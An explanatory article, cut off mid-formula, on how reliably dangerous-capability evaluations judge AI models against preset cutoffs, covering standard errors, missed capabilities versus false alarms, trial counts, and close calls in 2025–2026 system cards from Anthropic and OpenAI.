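# How reliable are dangerous-capability evaluations scored once against a fixed cutoff?

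## What a threshold evaluation decides and how its verdict can be wrong

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do things that would make severe harm more likely, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. Developers run them before releasing a new model, and sometimes during training. In many of these tests, the developer compares the model's score with a cutoff chosen beforehand, and what the company does next depends partly on which side of the cutoff the score falls. But the score comes from a limited set of questions, and the model does not always answer the same question the same way. A second run could therefore give a different score and, if the first score was close to the cutoff, a different verdict. The chance of a different verdict depends on how many questions the test contains, how often the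 model attempts each one, and how close the model's real ability is to the cutoff.

### From capability threshold to action

A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in words, that would pose severe risk. According to the survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most developers' published safety policies describe such thresholds, and developers compare evaluation results with them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

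No developer can directly test whether a model could cause serious harm without doing something terrible, so evaluators use proxy tasks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual workflow. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for each route, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer responds, for example by withholding the model.

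Deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability requires a number to compare its score with. For its automated evaluations, OpenAI sets what it calls indicative thresholds, which are levels of performance chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Such a number is a cutoff, and the finding that a score lies above or below it is a verdict. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a similar "alert threshold", which may also draw on expert opinion. Google sets it with a safety buffer, so that a model should reach the alert threshold before it reaches the level that concerns the company.

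The verdict alone does not decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group considers the results with other evidence. It can then decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. These rules date from April 2025, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising them.

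OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole process in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity and was pausing internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded from further benchmarks and expert assessments that the model did meet the threshold. In the meantime, it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Because so much evidence agreed, an unlucky score on one test would probably have changed little. A noisy score can do more damage when it is low, it is the main evidence, and nobody looks further.

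### Items, trials and reruns

An item is one task or question in an evaluation. A trial is one attempt by a model at one item, and a rerun is another trial on the same item with nothing deliberately changed. Suppose an evaluation has five items, three trials per item, and a cutoff of 50%. In these invented results, 1 marks a correct answer and 0 an incorrect one.

| Item | First trial | First rerun | Second rerun | Average |
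|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All items | 60% | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The model got nine of fifteen trials right, so its score is 60% and the verdict is "above the cutoff". If the evaluator had run only one trial per item and gotten the results in the middle column, the same model would have scored 40% and the verdict would have been "below the cutoff".

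This evaluation is still "scored once", even with fifteen trials in it. The evaluator carried out one procedure (these five items with three trials each, this prompt and this grading method), got one number and compared it with the cutoff. Averaging over trials makes the number steadier, but it doesn't show how much the number would change if someone repeated the whole procedure. The columns give some indication of how much reruns would vary, but not of how the result would change with five other items or a different grader, because the evaluator varied neither.

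The model's true score is the average it would get over endless repetitions of the procedure. No one can observe that average, so the evaluator has to judge from one number, the observed 60%, which side of the cutoff the true score is on.

### Missed capabilities and false alarms

A verdict is wrong if it places a model below the cutoff when the model's true score is above it (a missed capability), or above the cutoff when the true score is below it (a false alarm).

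Missing a capability and raising a false alarm have very different consequences. OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If an evaluation misses a capability, a model that could contribute to harm on that scale may be released without the safeguards meant for it. A false alarm takes up time and engineering work and makes the model less useful. Nothing suggests that the verdict on Astra was false, but the case shows what can follow an above-cutoff verdict. OpenAI held back some large training runs, planned to restrict advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and warned that its extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate users, including people defending computer systems. Most of this would be unnecessary for a model that lacked the capability.

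Developers therefore have reason to tolerate more false alarms than missed capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, says in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that developers may prefer to send too many models on for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than extra testing.

That argument compares a missed capability with *extra testing*, though, and an above-cutoff verdict can lead to much more than that. A high rate of false alarms is tolerable if the cutoff only triggers a closer look. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so a false alarm there would be far more disruptive. An evaluation's designers therefore need to know what action a cutoff triggers before they can say how many false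 alarms and missed capabilities they can accept.

A missed capability is also more likely than a false alarm to go unnoticed until release. A high score prompts further study, which may reveal a false alarm. After scores below the indicative thresholds, OpenAI's advisory group may conclude that the capability is absent and recommend nothing more.

### Reliability, validity and bias

Both kinds of wrong verdict concern the true score and the cutoff. Whether the items and the cutoff capture the danger is a separate question, and the two are easy to confuse. Reliability is the degree to which a procedure gives the same result when repeated, while validity is the degree to which that result measures what people want to know. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly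 reliable but inaccurate. A thermometer whose readings vary at random is unreliable, and so it can't be an accurate guide to the temperature either.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, describes a study in which non-experts with access to a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also describes a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. Even if both findings repeated every time, they would still suggest different conclusions about the danger, because writing a protocol is only part of making a virus, and no number of extra trials on the written task would show whether a model helps with the rest.

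Random error raises a score on one run and lowers it on another, so it tends to average out, whereas bias shifts the score in the same direction every time. The standard worry in this field is bias from weak elicitation. Elicitation is the work evaluators do to draw out a model's full ability, for example with good prompts, tools and extra training. Barnett and Thiergart warn that evaluators who do too little of it may wrongly believe that a model cannot do a task. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use.

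Repeating an evaluation doesn't correct for a weak setup. The true score is the average that the procedure would produce over many runs, so if every run uses the same weak setup, the true score is itself low. A thousand reruns would then give a precise, repeatable below-cutoff verdict, even for a model that an attacker with better tools could put to use. This isn't strictly a missed capability, because the verdict matches the true score, but the consequences could be just as bad.

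The same factor can bias one evaluation and add random error to another. Models often answer differently when the wording or layout of a prompt changes, even with random sampling switched off. If an evaluator uses one template throughout, the template's effect is part of every score, so repeating the evaluation cannot reveal it. If the evaluator picks a template at random for each run, the effect appears as variation between runs. Using one template makes the scores look more reliable, but the evaluator learns less about the model.

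### Fixed-set and domain targets

Before calculating an error, evaluators must also choose which items the true score covers, and reports often leave this choice unstated. The fixed-set target is the model's true score on exactly the items in the evaluation. The domain target is its true score on all the items from which the evaluation's items came. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, respectively, in *New Report*, its February 2026 summary of guidance on AI evaluation statistics.

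Item E in the table, which the model got wrong all three times, shows why the choice of target matters. For the fixed-set target, E counts for a fifth of the score, and enough reruns would estimate the model's success rate on it precisely. For the domain target, E is one draw from a large stock of possible questions. Rerunning E cannot show whether that stock contains many similar questions or hardly any, so finding out requires testing more items.

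A score is therefore a less certain estimate of the domain target than of the fixed-set target. NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and calculated confidence intervals (ranges of plausible values for the true score) for both targets. The intervals for the domain target were wider because they included the uncertainty from which questions the benchmark happened to contain. Two models could differ significantly on the benchmark but not over the wider domain.

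NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator. The domain target usually fits dangerous capabilities better, since a capability threshold concerns what a model could help people do in the world rather than how it answers a few particular questions. The fixed-set target makes sense when the items cover everything of interest, or when a developer wants to know whether a new version outperforms the old one on the same test. An evaluator who chooses the domain target must also say what the domain is and why the items are a fair sample of it.

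Astra shows how far apart the two targets can be. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model might have met the test material in training. It built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The perfect score may have been quite correct for the original items. As a guide to flaws that Astra had never seen it was worth much less, and OpenAI needed new items to find out. (Astra still did far better on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.)

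### The standard error and the distance from the cutoff

The standard error is the typical distance between an observed score and the true score. In the simplest case an evaluator draws *n* items independently from the domain, gives the model one trial at each and marks every answer right or wrong. The number of right answers then behaves like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a weighted coin, and the standard error has a short formula, the binomial one:

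standard error = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

Here *p* is the true score as a proportion. Evaluators do not know it, so they use the observed score instead. With 100 items and a true score of 50%, the formula gives √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or five percentage points. To halve that, the evaluator needs four times as many items.

The formula assumes independent trials, but the trials in the table above are not independent. It gives a standard error of about 13 points if we enter all fifteen trials and about 22 if we enter only the five items. For the domain target, the right figure is between these, because three attempts at item B give more information than one attempt but less than one attempt at each of three different items. For the fixed-set target, even the smaller figure is a little too large, because it treats differences in difficulty between the items as chance variation.

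An error of five points matters more the closer a model's true score is to the cutoff. In an evaluation with 100 items, one trial each, and a cutoff of 50%, a model with a true score of 70% is more than four standard errors above the cutoff, and fewer than one evaluation in ten thousand would put it below. At a true score of 60%, about one in fifty would. The rate rises to about one in six at 55% and about one in three at 52%. The standard error hardly changes across these cases, going from 4.6 points at a true score of 70% to 5.0 at 52%.

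The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that when a model is far from any worrying level of capability, even a large measurement error would not make it appear close, and a modest rise in its score need not trigger an in-depth assessment. It adds that near the threshold, a small improvement on a benchmark could be meaningful progress toward danger.

A model whose true score equals the cutoff is the limiting case. Extra measurements shrink the standard error, but the model remains about as likely to pass as to fail. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) proves the equivalent result for how manufacturers approve production processes: when the true value equals the threshold, the chance of approval approaches one half as the sample grows.

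## How AI developers set cutoffs and report scores against them

To judge a reported verdict, a reader needs to know how many standard errors separate the score from the cutoff. Calculating this requires the cutoff, the score, the number of items and trials, and some measure of how much the trials varied. Developers publish such results mainly in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, usually gives the cutoff and the score in its 2025 and 2026 cards, but it often omits the other information, even when the score is within about a percentage point of the cutoff.

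### What each company compares a score with

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) all choose numbers in advance, under different names, and all three leave room for other evidence.

| Company | Name for the cutoff | Relation to the capability threshold | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Rule-out" or "rule-in" threshold in 2025, "benchmark of notable capability" in 2026 | An early sign that a model may be near or past the threshold | Expert testing, trials with human participants, staff surveys |
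| OpenAI | Indicative threshold | A sign that a model may have reached the threshold | Expert testing and laboratory studies, which an internal advisory group weighs |
| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold | Set with a safety buffer, so that a model reaches it before the level that concerns the company | Expert opinion |

The capability thresholds are written descriptions, so someone has to judge what a score implies about whether a model meets them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of these weapons. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can stand in for the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new kinds.

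OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity is similar. According to OpenAI, a model meets it if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and called it the company's first model at the Critical level. No benchmark score translates directly into "many" systems, so classifying Astra took judgment as well as scores.

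### Where the numbers come from

Anthropic sets cutoffs in several ways, some easier to defend than others. In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, it used human performance as the cutoff for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions that combine text and images. A model reaches the cutoff if it scores at least 22.1%, the experts' average. A human baseline makes the cutoff easy to interpret, but it is estimated from a limited group of people and so has its own standard error.

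For some tests of AI research, Anthropic converts scores into hours of skilled work. In one task, the model must speed up performance-critical code. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about one hour to achieve a fourfold speedup and about eight hours to achieve a 200-fold speedup, and it set the cutoff at 100-fold. For software engineering, it started from the standard that a model should reliably complete most tasks that would take an entry-level engineer two to eight hours. It then selected the 45 problems that should take more than an hour from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, and set the cutoff at a success rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials.

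Other cutoffs rest more on judgment. Anthropic uses a cutoff of 0.6, on a weighted average, for a set of research tasks based on its own staff's work, and concedes that the line between weak and strong performance on them is subjective. It set no cutoff for a set of "creative biology" questions, on which biology PhDs averaged 14% in a preliminary test and Opus 4.5 scored 52.4%. Anthropic considered it unclear what score should count as worrying and did not use the test as strong evidence for ruling anything out. Outscoring experts therefore has no formal consequence on this test, although it counts as reaching the cutoff on the VCT.

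Some cutoffs are meant to rule a capability out, and others to rule it in. A rule-out cutoff is low enough that a score below it should show that the model lacks the capability, but a score above it is inconclusive. A rule-in cutoff is high enough that a score above it counts as evidence that the model has the capability. In 2025, Anthropic used both kinds for its two long-form virology tasks: a score below 50% ruled the capability out, a score above 80% ruled it in, and a score in between called for more evaluation. A score that is low by chance therefore does the most harm at a rule-out cutoff, where it can lead a developer to conclude wrongly that the model lacks the capability.

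### The Claude Mythos 5.1 card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. They are the same model, but Fable is for everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic tested the Mythos version for dangerous biological capabilities with five kinds of automated evaluation. It discloses the following about each in the text and figure captions.

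| Evaluation | Items | Trials | Cutoff | Result | Measure of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | One long task | Not given | Above 0.80 | 0.81 | Not given |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | One long task | Not given | Above 0.80 | 0.87 | Not given |
| VCT | Not given | Mean over all trials, number not given | 0.221 | 0.58 | 95% interval |
| Evading DNA screening | 10 pathogens, 5 criteria each | Mean over all trials, number not given | All 10 pathogens, by at least one method | 1 pathogen | 95% interval |
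| Designing RNA sequences | One dataset | 8 | 75th percentile of human participants | Above | Individual runs plotted |
| Predicting whether virus shells assemble | 1,000 sequences | 8 per condition | Score of an existing program | Above | Individual runs plotted |

The long-form virology tasks test whether a model can design the whole process of acquiring a dangerous pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on task 1, one percentage point above the cutoff of 0.80. Anthropic does not say how many attempts produced this score, how much they varied, or whether 0.81 is an average or the best result. It refers readers to earlier cards for details. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reported the best of five attempts for task 1 and a "pass@5" score, which also credits success within five attempts, for task 2. If the Mythos 5.1 score is also a best result, the model's average could easily be below the cutoff,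 because the best of several attempts is usually higher than their average.

A margin of one point may mean little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 0.81 is the average of ten attempts, and single attempts typically land ten points from the model's true score. The standard error is then about three points, three times the distance to the cutoff. If the model's true score were exactly 0.81, nearly four in ten repetitions of the ten-attempt evaluation would average 0.80 or lower. The 0.87 on task 2 would be about two standard errors above the cutoff, which is much better evidence that the true score exceeds it.

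These figures apply only to the fixed-set target. Each virology task has many subtasks, but they all concern one biological agent, so the task is a single long item. Two such items give little evidence of how Mythos 5.1 would do with other agents.

On the VCT, by contrast, the missing details hardly matter. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, 36 points above the experts' average. Even with 100 questions and one trial each, the binomial formula would give a standard error of about five points, which would put the score seven standard errors above the cutoff. When Anthropic changed the software that runs the test, the scores of two earlier models moved by three or four points. A shift of that size would be enough to change the result on virology task 1, but not on the VCT.

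Anthropic discloses the most about the two evaluations it ran with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. In one, the model receives measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicts the values for others, and designs new sequences to score as high as possible. Fifty-seven people had done the same task. The lower cutoff is the 75th percentile of their scores, and the higher cutoff is the best participant's score. Mythos 5.1 was above the lower cutoff on both design and prediction, and on prediction it was also above the 90th percentile. One of its eight attempts beat the best human on prediction, but this does not count as exceeding the higher cutoff because Anthropic applies the cutoffs to the model's mean score.

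Anthropic plotted each run separately, so readers can see roughly how much the runs varied. However, according to the caption for the design scores, Anthropic kept the lines for the means but left out the points for runs below the median human result. Those runs would best show how badly an attempt can go.

In the other evaluation, the model estimates the chance that each of 1,000 altered virus shells will assemble correctly. The cutoff is the score from a simple application of ESM-2, an existing program trained on protein sequences. Mythos 5.1 used only its own reasoning, and its average score over eight attempts was above the cutoff. The comparison is well defined, but the two tests together cover only a small part of what a weapons developer would need. Anthropic calls both "necessary but insufficient" early indicators.

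None of these verdicts seems to have changed what Anthropic did. It was already treating earlier models as if they had CB-1 capabilities, without being certain that they did, and it gave Mythos 5.1 the matching safeguards. It concluded from the scores that the model "may cross" CB-1, but a score of 0.79 on task 1 would almost certainly have led to the same safeguards. The harder decision was about CB-2, for which Anthropic relied on experts who worked with the model. It judged that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 because the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and gave estimates without proper caution.

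### Near misses in the Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cards

The Opus 4.5 card contains three scores very close to their cutoffs. At the time, Anthropic was trying to rule out two capability thresholds. "AI R&D-4" meant a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. "CBRN-4" meant a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program.

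Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on the research tasks with the 0.6 cutoff. Anthropic had set that cutoff so that a lower score would confidently rule out AI R&D-4 and a higher one would call for closer scrutiny. The card doesn't give the number of tasks or attempts, so nobody outside the company can work out the standard error, which would have to be tiny for a margin of 0.004 to mean much. If every trial were scored right or wrong, the evaluators would need about 60,000 independent trials for 0.604 to be two standard errors above 0.6. These tasks allow partial credit, which would probably reduce the number of trials needed, but it would still be far more than any plausible evaluation of long research tasks could include.

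Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 software problems, or 47%, which was just below the 50% cutoff. Two more would have put it above. The rule called for an average over ten trials, but Anthropic reported a count of problems and did not explain how it had combined the trials. If the score is used to estimate performance across the wider domain of such problems, ten trials on each of the 45 give a standard error between 2.4 and 7.4 points. The low figure assumes that attempts at the same problem are no more alike than attempts at different ones, and the high figure assumes that every rerun repeats the first result. The score was 3.3 points below the cutoff, so the true score could be on either side of it.

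The CBRN-4 result closest to a cutoff came from a trial in which PhD-level experts wrote step-by-step protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. One group used Opus 4.5, and a control group had only the internet. Before the trial, Anthropic registered two results that would be an important signal: an average score more than twice the control group's, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. The Opus 4.5 group averaged 0.668, 1.97 times the control group's score, and made 5.8 critical failures.

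Those figures imply that the control group averaged about 0.34. If it had averaged half a percentage point less, the ratio would have reached 2. The text doesn't give the number of participants or an interval for the ratio. In a small trial, a single weak protocol in the control group could lower the average by that much. The average of 5.8 critical failures was much further from its cutoff.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had crossed neither threshold. For AI R&D-4, it acknowledged that the model had "roughly reached" the benchmark cutoffs below which it could easily rule out the threshold, so it turned to a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily. None believed that it could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Their median estimate was that it doubled their productivity, below the survey's cutoff of tripling it. Anthropic also considered it notable that the model had only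 just reached the benchmark cutoffs.

That last argument has some merit about the model's ability, since a score of 0.604 is weaker evidence of danger than 0.9. But it changes the purpose of the cutoff. Anthropic had chosen 0.6 as the level below which it could be confident, and a score barely above it doesn't justify that confidence. For CBRN-4, the company admitted that the case for ruling out the threshold was "less clear" than it would have liked, partly because it knew too little about how state weapons programs work.

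Three months later, in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again wrote that the model had roughly reached the benchmark cutoffs, but it now based its AI R&D-4 decision primarily on qualitative impressions and a staff survey. None of the 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future tools. Some thought it could with sufficiently powerful software around it, and in one automated test an experimental setup had more than doubled the model's performance.

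In the virology trial, Anthropic found Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful to experts than Opus 4.5, with somewhat lower scores and more critical errors, even though the new model did better on a suite of biology tests. Opus 4.6 may really have been a slightly worse assistant, but chance differences between small groups of people could also have produced the drop. If chance did produce it, chance could as easily have pushed Opus 4.5 from 1.97 to above 2.

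### From rule-outs to overall judgment

During 2026 Anthropic moved away from using cutoffs to settle whether a model had a capability. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out its capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that version 3.0 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, put less emphasis on binary rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic now also publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models together.

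In the Opus 4.5 card, a score above 80% on the virology tasks ruled a model in for Anthropic's third level of safeguards. By September 2026, the cutoff was still 80%, but a higher score only made the performance "notable". Anthropic did not run its automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1. It explained that recent models had exceeded the best human results on many of these tests, so they no longer contributed much to its decisions.

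Anthropic has changed its cutoff for the test of evading DNA screening. In 2025, a model reached the cutoff if it could design workable DNA for at least one pathogen and evade several screening methods. In the Mythos 5.1 card, even the "low concern" level requires success on all ten pathogens. Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one, which is far below the new cutoff but might have reached the old one, depending on how many screening methods the design evaded. Anthropic doubts the test's reliability because the automatic grading may reject workable designs and accept useless ones, and it plans to drop the test.

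Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists updated capability thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now reaches the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. Replacing every researcher is much harder than replacing one at entry level. The acceleration condition makes the threshold easier to reach, since progress could speed up a great deal while people still did part of the work.

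Anthropic has also made some verdicts less important by adopting safeguards before it knows whether a model needs them, so that a missed capability does less damage. When it released Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report that met the AI R&D-4 standard for every later model that was clearly more capable, so it would no longer have to make difficult calls about models near the threshold. It also restricted access to biology research more widely for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 than for weaker models, although it had not placed either above CB-2. OpenAI also acted early in June 2025, when it outlined stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the High threshold in biology.

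But that works only as long as the company is willing to accept the burdens of the next level up. For Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic called its decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The safety buffer in Google's alert thresholds covers measurement error only if it is larger than the error, and checking this requires knowing the size of both.

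### The criticism and the companies' reply

The clearest complaint about the newest reports is that nobody can tell what result would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic announced its latest pair of models on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card two days later in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many system cards, thinks that developers gather a lot of data and then decide largely by feel. In biology, the scores had risen and Anthropic judged them not high enough to change its conclusion, but it did not make clear what score would have been.

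The biology results that Mowshowitz quotes show how hard it can be to tell which scores would put a model above a cutoff. Teams worked on research scenarios with Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The first two results are impressive and the third is reassuring, but it is hard to say whether 30 working days, or a 5 for feasibility, would have put the model above CB-2.

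Mowshowitz nevertheless agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 and believes that this way of deciding usually gives good results. He disagrees with Anthropic about AI research. In the September card, one of Anthropic's two reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below the threshold was that it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Mowshowitz cites a report by METR, an independent evaluator, which estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. METR may have measured something different from what Anthropic meant, but if the two quantities are comparable, the estimate is weak evidence that the true figure is below 2.

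A score above the cutoff does not always lead to a clear conclusion either. In a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run campaigns to influence people, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with a "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because models were already scoring near the top of the test and because the targets were simulated people. Both doubts are reasonable, but they were also reasons to distrust a high score before anyone ran the test. A cutoff is more useful if its designers settle such doubts first.

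The second complaint is that information about error is missing. Anthropic's own cards include it for some scores but not others. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 scored 59.27% ± 1.34% over 1,335 trials on Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work. In the same document, it gave no trial count or margin for the 0.604 that bore on AI R&D-4. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an index of general capability to judge whether progress was speeding up, and it reported the model's score as 162.0, with a 95% interval of 158.2 to 169.0. It gave no interval for the virology score, which was one point from its cutoff.

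Even when a company publishes a margin, readers may not be able to tell whether it is meant for the fixed-set target or the domain target. The ±1.34 points for Terminal-Bench is exactly what the binomial formula gives for 1,335 independent trials. But the benchmark has only 89 tasks, which Anthropic attempted 15 times each when it tested Opus 4.6, also for a total of 1,335 trials. The margin is if anything slightly too wide for the fixed-set target. It is too narrow for the domain target, where the right figure could be as high as 5.2 points, the standard error for 89 items with one trial each.

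Anthropic has replied, in effect, that its cutoffs are conservative and that it does not base decisions on any single score. Both points have merit. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported the highest biology score achieved by any version of the model, which makes a missed capability less likely. It regarded the cutoffs in the virology trial as highly conservative because a protocol with even one critical failure would probably not work, so a model could reach the cutoff while its users still produced useless plans. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic describes its automated biology tests as necessary but not sufficient for a decision, which is why it also relies on expert testing.

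A low, conservative cutoff is most useful while models score below it. If a model scores far below it, random error is unlikely to have hidden a dangerous capability. Once models score above it, crossing it may mean little because it was set so low, and the company needs another standard. Anthropic was in this position with Opus 4.5 and had no higher cutoff ready for the research tasks.

The reply that no single score decides the outcome is stronger, because random errors in separate tests seldom all point the same way. A conclusion based on many tests is therefore less likely to depend on one unlucky run. But the other evidence can vary too. The CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1 drew on ratings from a small panel whose members sometimes disagreed. For instance, two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. Anthropic published the individual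 ratings, but no estimate of how often a different panel would have led it to the same conclusion.

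## How many trials a verdict on one success rate needs

An evaluator can calculate, before testing a model, how many trials a trustworthy verdict will need. The simplest calculation assumes that each trial either succeeds or fails, independently of the others and with the same chance of success. Real evaluations rarely meet these assumptions. For instance, reruns of one item are not independent evidence about a wider domain. Such complications usually raise the number of trials needed, so the simple calculation gives a reasonable minimum.

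### Stating the claim first

Before trials can support a claim that a model cannot reliably complete a dangerous task, the evaluator has to define "reliably." This means choosing the rate to exclude, which is the lowest success rate that would count as having the capability. That rate might be 80% for a task an attacker could attempt only once, or 1% for a task an attacker could attempt hundreds of times.

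The evaluator must also decide how small a difference matters. If the rate to exclude is 80%, a model with a true rate of 79.9% is below it, but telling the two rates apart would take about a million trials, and the difference is too small to matter. So the evaluator picks a lower rate, say 70%, and requires only that the test usually rule out the capability in models at or below that rate.

The last two choices are error probabilities: the chance of missing a capability when the model's true rate equals the rate to exclude, and the chance of a false alarm when it equals the lower rate. Researchers in many fields normally accept a 5% chance of announcing a discovery that isn't real and a 20% chance of missing a real one. For dangerous capabilities it makes more sense to apply the 5% limit to missed capabilities, because they do more harm than false alarms. The test's power is the chance that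 it rules out the capability when it should, so a 20% false-alarm rate means 80% power.

These probabilities describe the testing procedure, not any single result. In *Error control*, Lakens quotes the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, who in 1933 described tests as rules for behavior that keep people from being wrong too often in the long run. If an evaluator tested many models whose true rate was exactly the rate to exclude, a 5% limit would let at most about one in twenty pass. A particular model with a reassuring score does not necessarily have a 5% chance of being dangerous, because that chance also depends on how likely the danger was before the test.

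### When the model never succeeds

The easiest result to analyze is no successes in *n* trials. If the model's true success rate is *p*₀, each trial has a probability of 1 − *p*₀ of being unsuccessful, and the probability that all *n* are unsuccessful is (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ. To limit the chance of a missed capability to 5%, the evaluator needs

(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − *p*₀) is negative, gives

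*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*₀)

| Rate to exclude | Trials needed, all unsuccessful |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answer, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

These numbers are strict minimums. With 20 trials, even zero successes cannot rule out a 5% success rate, because a model with that rate would fail every trial 36% of the time.

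A plan that allows no successes also produces many false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 trials, and one success prevents the evaluator from ruling out a rate of 5%. Running more trials and allowing a few successes reduces this problem. Each plan below limits the chance of missing a true rate of 5% to one in twenty.

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of ruling out 5% if the true rate is 1% |
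|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The evaluator has to pick a plan before starting. Suppose someone intends to run 59 trials, sees one success, and runs another 34 hoping to see no more. Either plan is sound if chosen in advance, but switching between them gives the model two chances to be cleared, and the probability of missing a true rate of 5% rises to about 7.5%. Sequential tests let evaluators look at results as they go, but need stricter stopping rules to compensate.

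### A cutoff in the middle of the range

When the rate to exclude is something like 80%, a model can succeed often and still be below it, so the evaluator has to choose a cutoff between the rate to exclude, *p*₀, and the lower rate, *p*₁. The usual calculation is the normal approximation, which treats scores as if they followed a bell curve centered on the true rate. On such a curve, 5% of scores are more than 1.645 standard errors below the center, and 20% are more than 0.842 standard errors above it. The cutoff should therefore be 1.645 standard errors below *p*₀ and 0.842 above *p*₁. Both distances have to fit into the gap between the two rates, and solving for the number of trials gives

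*n* = [ ( 1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) ) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁) ]²

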